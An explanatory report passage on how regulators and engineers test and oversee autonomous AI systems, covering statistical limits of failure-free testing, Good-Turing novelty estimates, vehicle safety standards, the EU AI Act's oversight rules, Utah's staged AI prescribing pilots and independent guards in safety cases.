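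Under the same arrangement in breast screening, radiologists would read only the mammograms that the AI does not rule out. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined 85,220 mammograms that an AI tool would have ruled out. Those mammograms included 223 cancers, 141 of which radiologists had caught in ordinary practice. The radiologists had missed another 66 cancers among the mammograms that the AI would have kept for them. Even if they found 70% of those by concentrating on fewer images, the programme would miss 95 more cancers than before, or about one for every 900 mammograms it no longer read.

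## Rules and tests for letting a system act alone

A company that wants to remove the human reviewer has to show that its system's harmful errors are rare enough to tolerate. Ordinary testing can measure how often common errors occur, but measuring very rare ones takes more trials than most companies can run. Regulators also have to decide which events a company should be ready for and how quickly it may reduce human checks.

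### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a share *F* of its trials, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance that *n* trials in a row all go well is

(1 − F)ⁿ

If this chance is only 5% and the *n* trials did go well, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *F*. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

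The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small *F*, ln(1 − F) is about −F. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *n* is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the more recent rate of about one death per 80 million miles, *n* would be 240 million miles.

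These figures are minimums, since a single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does at least as well.

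Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe before people start using them. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. A taxi fleet that drives four million miles a week would cover the required 275 million miles in 16 months, so a large operator can now gather this evidence, but only by exposing the public to the risk it is trying to measure.

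The result also depends on where and how the cars drove. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) adds that the cars and the human drivers must face the same conditions with the same frequency. Miles driven on dry roads in Phoenix are poor evidence about driving in snow. Miles driven with older software may also be poor evidence about a new version, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

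Even a very large total mileage gives little information about any one rare situation. If the cars encountered 30 police roadblocks in 275 million miles and handled all 30 correctly, their failure rate at roadblocks could still be almost 10%, because cars with a 9.5% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of handling all 30 correctly (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation gives no upper limit on the failure rate in a situation that never arose during the test.

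### The chance of meeting something new

A different formula estimates how often a system will meet a kind of event that is not yet in its records. Alan Turing devised it while working on German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

where *N* is the number of events in the log and n₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind. If 120 of 10,000 logged events are the only one of their kind, the next event has about a 1.2% chance of being new.

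Of the 10,000 events in the log, 120 are the only one of their kind, so if any one of them were removed, the log would contain no match for it. Each removed event represents the next one to arrive, so about 1.2% of new events should have no match either.

The estimate is fairly precise if its assumptions hold. Its standard error is roughly √(n₁ + 2n₂) / N, where n₂ is the number of kinds that occur exactly twice. If n₂ is 60, the standard error is 0.15 percentage points, and the 95% range runs from about 0.9% to 1.5%. The chance of at least one new kind among the next 100 events would be about 70%.

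The main assumption is that every event comes independently from the same unchanging source, but fleets of cars routinely violate it. If ten cars pass the same burst water main, the log contains ten events of one kind. Treating them as a single incident would raise n₁ by one, but counting all ten adds nothing to n₁ and makes the estimate too low.

A changing world causes a more serious error. If the company starts a service in another city, or a new type of electric scooter goes on sale, the true chance of something new rises while the estimate stays the same. The company can check for this by calculating the estimate from an old part of the log and comparing it with the share of new kinds in the later part. If the estimate was 1.2% and the later share was 4%, the formula is not safe to use for that service.

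Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind of event. A log will have many more unique entries if it separates mattresses from ladders than if it records every object on the road as "obstacle". The log contains only what the system or a person noticed, so a vehicle that cannot tell lava from rock would record lava as an ordinary rock. The estimate also does not measure how harmful new events are. If one new kind of event in 100 caused a serious accident, about one event in 8,300 would be both new and serious, but the log contains no evidence for the one-in-100 figure.

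### Known and unknown hazards

The safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even when no part is broken. For example, software can run exactly as written and still steer a car into a closed lane. The standard calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, the term NHTSA used in its July letter about emergency scenes.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous for its vehicle. The examples in this table come from the earlier cases.

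| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An ordinary junction the car handles well | Freeway construction, when Waymo began its freeway service |
| Unknown | Most of the odd things a car will encounter | A pedestrian under the car after a collision that the software misread, for Cruise before October 2023 |

The maker has to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known hazards, it can change the design, narrow the operational design domain and test each scenario. It has to search for unknown hazards through long drives on varied roads, simulations with random combinations of conditions, and reports from vehicles already in use. Engineers can then work on any hazard it finds as a known one.

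This is a sensible division of the work, and the two formulas can help with the search. The number of failure-free miles puts an upper bound on the total risk from both groups, and a falling Good-Turing estimate suggests that further searching under the same conditions will find fewer new kinds of scenario. But neither can show that the unknown group is empty. The standard sets no single acceptable level of risk for all vehicles, so each maker has to choose and defend its own. Most of Waymo's recalls involved known kinds of scenario, where the standard's requirements are clearest and a company's failures are hardest to excuse.

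### Collisions that a maker should have foreseen

Vehicle law must define what a maker is responsible for. The UN's Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires these systems to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

For some manoeuvres the regulation says exactly what "preventable" means. When a slower car moves into the lane ahead, the original text requires the system to avoid a collision if

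time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The time is in seconds, and *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time the system needs if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds allow for its reaction. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A laboratory can test this repeatedly, and a maker can know in advance whether its system passes.

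"Foreseeable" has no such formula. Waymo's executives and NHTSA disagreed about whether the failures of its cars were edge cases, and under a foreseeability test, Waymo's duties to other road users would depend on how that disagreement was resolved. It makes more sense to ask what a competent maker would have considered than what a particular maker thought of, because the second test would give a careless maker fewer duties than a careful one. What is foreseeable also changes with time. Once one company's car has dragged a person it hit, every other maker can foresee that happening, if the details are public.

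An event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen falls outside this duty. Regulation 157 partly fills the gap by requiring the system to recognise when it is reaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system must stop the car. This depends on the system detecting those limits, and on a fallback that may itself be wrong.

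The UN's broader regulation on automated driving, whose text a UN working party approved in January 2026, depends less on lists of manoeuvres. A maker has to present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, show that it manages safety properly throughout the company, and monitor its vehicles in use. The vehicle is judged against a competent and careful human driver. This standard is better for unlisted events, because people can ask what such a driver would have done even if no engineer had thought of the situation. In the Cruise crash, such a driver would have stopped and looked before driving on. But the United States does not apply the UN's vehicle approvals, so neither regulation would have bound Cruise.

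### Contact with emergency services in California

California's 2026 rules for driverless cars include measures that can work even if nobody predicted the event. Operators must keep a telephone line for emergency services, answer it within 30 seconds and fit their cars with a two-way voice link. Emergency officials can send an operator an electronic boundary around a scene, and the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

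A car that receives such a boundary does not need to identify the cause, which could be a gas leak, a siege or something its makers never imagined. The rule gives the car information from people who can see the scene, as an eruption warning would for the vehicle near lava. It works only if an official has time to send the boundary and the car can move. The cars that stalled at dark traffic lights in San Francisco could not have left the area even if they had received a boundary.

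The California DMV can also impose targeted restrictions on an operator, such as limits on the number of cars or on the area, speed or weather in which they drive. The November freeway ban on Waymo was one such restriction, and it did not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. A regulator that can impose a limited penalty may act sooner, while the evidence is still incomplete, than one that can only shut down the whole service. But the regulator has to identify the right conditions to restrict, and it usually learns what they are from incidents.

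### Human oversight in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system;
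- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For most uses, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so a company could argue that random audits and a runtime monitor are sufficient for a system that reports normal mammograms. Whether they are sufficient depends on how the word "effectively" is interpreted. In the experiments, experienced readers overlooked cancers that a tool had left unmarked, which suggests that being able to override a system is not enough. A stop control is also useful only where stopping is safe, and a Waymo car created a hazard by stopping on US 101.

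These duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set their start date at 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and at 2 August 2028 for products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The first group's duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, and a maker that follows them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

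The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late. But according to Legal 500, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. An X-ray reader that goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years, although medical device law would still cover it. The exemption may also discourage manufacturers from making major improvements. The rules do not apply directly to two types of physical machine. The amendment removed AI in products under the EU's machinery law, according to Mondaq, and cars have their own approval law.

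### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has tried to reduce human review in stages, with a test before each reduction. On 5 October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The patient photographs their face from five angles and answers health questions. The app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

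For the first 100 patients in Utah's pilot of an AI prescribing app, two doctors approve each prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. Accounts of the sample differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly check, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan to review 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement, also gives at least 10%. A weekly check would reveal a common fault sooner, but a rare fault is likely to appear only if the sample is large enough.

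The table applies the formula for failure-free trials to each stage. It assumes one prescription per patient, reviewers who recognise every error, and 10,000 prescriptions in the last stage.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Error rate with a 95% chance of appearing at least once | Chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand, first 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 10% |
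| Review afterwards, next 400 patients | 400 | 0.75% | 33% |
| Both of these together | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 10% sample of 10,000 prescriptions | 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |

The first stage can therefore reveal an error that affects one patient in 30, but will probably miss one that affects one in 1,000. It is the only stage in which the review can prevent the harm. In the last stage, reviewers check a 10% sample, so on average the tenth faulty prescription is the first one they see, however rare the fault is.

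#### What the app has to achieve

The app can move to the next stage only if its prescriptions match the doctors' decisions in at least 95% of cases and it misses no "hard stops", meaning patients it should have passed to a doctor at once. According to ABC News, the company says there must also be no serious adverse events and the state must give written approval.

With only 100 patients, the agreement test is rather imprecise. An app whose true agreement rate was 90% would still pass about 6% of the time. The rule on hard stops is strict, but very few cases may test it. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. Suppose five of the first 100 patients had such a condition and the app referred all five. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because an app with that rate would refer all five about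 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Agreement with reviewers is also an imperfect measure of correctness. In an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another, according to slides from the State of Utah. This is good evidence that the software performs like a typical reviewer. But some disagreements are ordinary differences of opinion, and an error that most doctors would make counts as agreement.

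KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* also quotes Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. ASCO AI in Oncology cites the company's figure of over 96% agreement between clinicians and the app in real cases. If 10,000 cases produced no serious errors, that would limit the rate of such errors to 0.03%, but an agreement rate does not show how many of the disagreements were serious.

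Besides the review of samples, the pilot requires Nolla to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and throughout the last stage a doctor reviews every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. Patients check in weekly, and those who do not improve go to a clinician. These measures should find harm that a patient notices, but they are weaker if the app mistakes another skin disease for acne and the patient sees no reason to complain. A reviewer who looks at the same photographs may make the same mistake.

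#### Whether the stages are long enough

The small numbers are easier to defend because the possible harm is small. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app can prescribe only from a fixed list of creams, so it can't prescribe a dangerous drug even in a case nobody anticipated. The list probably protects patients more than the sampling does. For a drug that could kill, the same stages would be far too short. A fatal error affecting one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients.

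Utah requires doctors to review more cases when the drugs carry more risk. In a pilot run by the company Legion, software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor reviews the first 250 requests before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree with the software in over 98% of the first group and over 99% of the second. If none of those 1,250 cases contained a given error, its rate would be below about 0.24%. That is better than the 0.6% from Nolla's 500 patients, but still not very low for a medicine that might endanger someone if wrongly renewed.

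John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own, HealthDay reports. He said any tool that did so would have to meet very high standards, and he doubted that any could. The law is also unsettled. The state has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules, but Holland & Knight stress that federal law still applies and the agreement does not protect the company from liability. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA permission before the pilot began.

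### Safeguards that fail separately

If testing cannot show that a learned system is reliable enough, an engineer can limit how much depends on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Critical computer systems in traditional engineering often have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the earlier formula, showing this by testing would take three billion demands without a failure, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect its workings in enough detail.

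They recommend surrounding the learned component with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour and can step in. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(system fails) × P(guard misses it, given that the system has failed)

If the system fails once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one failure in 1,000, the combination fails once in a million. Testing the combination directly would take three million demands. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 demands for the system and 3,000 failures for the guard, and engineers can produce those failures deliberately.

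A guard that checks a system helps much less if the same events defeat both. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of the system's failures occur in thick fog, which also blinds the guard, both fail together at least once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. For an unanticipated event, nobody knows how likely the guard is to fail when the system does, because the failures engineers produce to test it are ones they have thought of. A guard that works on a different principle is more likely to help. In the Cruise crash, the check that stopped the car compared its wheel speeds and did not use the cameras or lidar.

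Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard that prevents vehicle collisions has to know where other road users are, and that usually only machine learning can provide this information. They suggest using several different types of perception, defining narrow operating conditions for each, and placing simpler guards around the guards that use machine learning. They contrast this with trying to make the learned component itself trustworthy through better training and testing, and accept that most real systems will need some of both.

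Independent guards do not solve every design problem. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, came from unexpected interactions between parts that were each working correctly. Waymo's school-bus fault was such an interaction. To find these faults, engineers have to analyse the whole system along with the people and traffic around it.

#### Putting the argument in writing

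Companies usually present the evidence for such a design in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build one for a system with learned components. The engineers start from the ways the whole system could cause harm and work out what each component must do to prevent it. For a pedestrian detector, the requirement might be a limit on how often it misses somebody at a given distance. Testers who did not build the model then check it on data kept out of training, and the results become evidence in the safety case.

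Traditional safety cases require most of the relevant knowledge in advance, so they poorly suit systems that work in open environments. Hodge and colleagues see out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a way to extend the safety argument to the period when the system is in use. A runtime monitor can check whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold and log each violation. The maker also needs a plan for responding immediately to an alert, judging its importance and correcting its cause.

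The argument depends on the detector, so it needs evidence that the detector works. The common confidence score that missed two-thirds of unfamiliar pictures in Li and colleagues' tests could support only a very modest claim, such as a small reduction in risk for a system with other safeguards. A detector with better results on known test collections could support a stronger claim, but those results would still be based on examples that somebody had chosen. If the claim is that the system will stop before an unfamiliar event causes harm, the safety case also needs evidence that the warning comes early enough and that stopping is safe.
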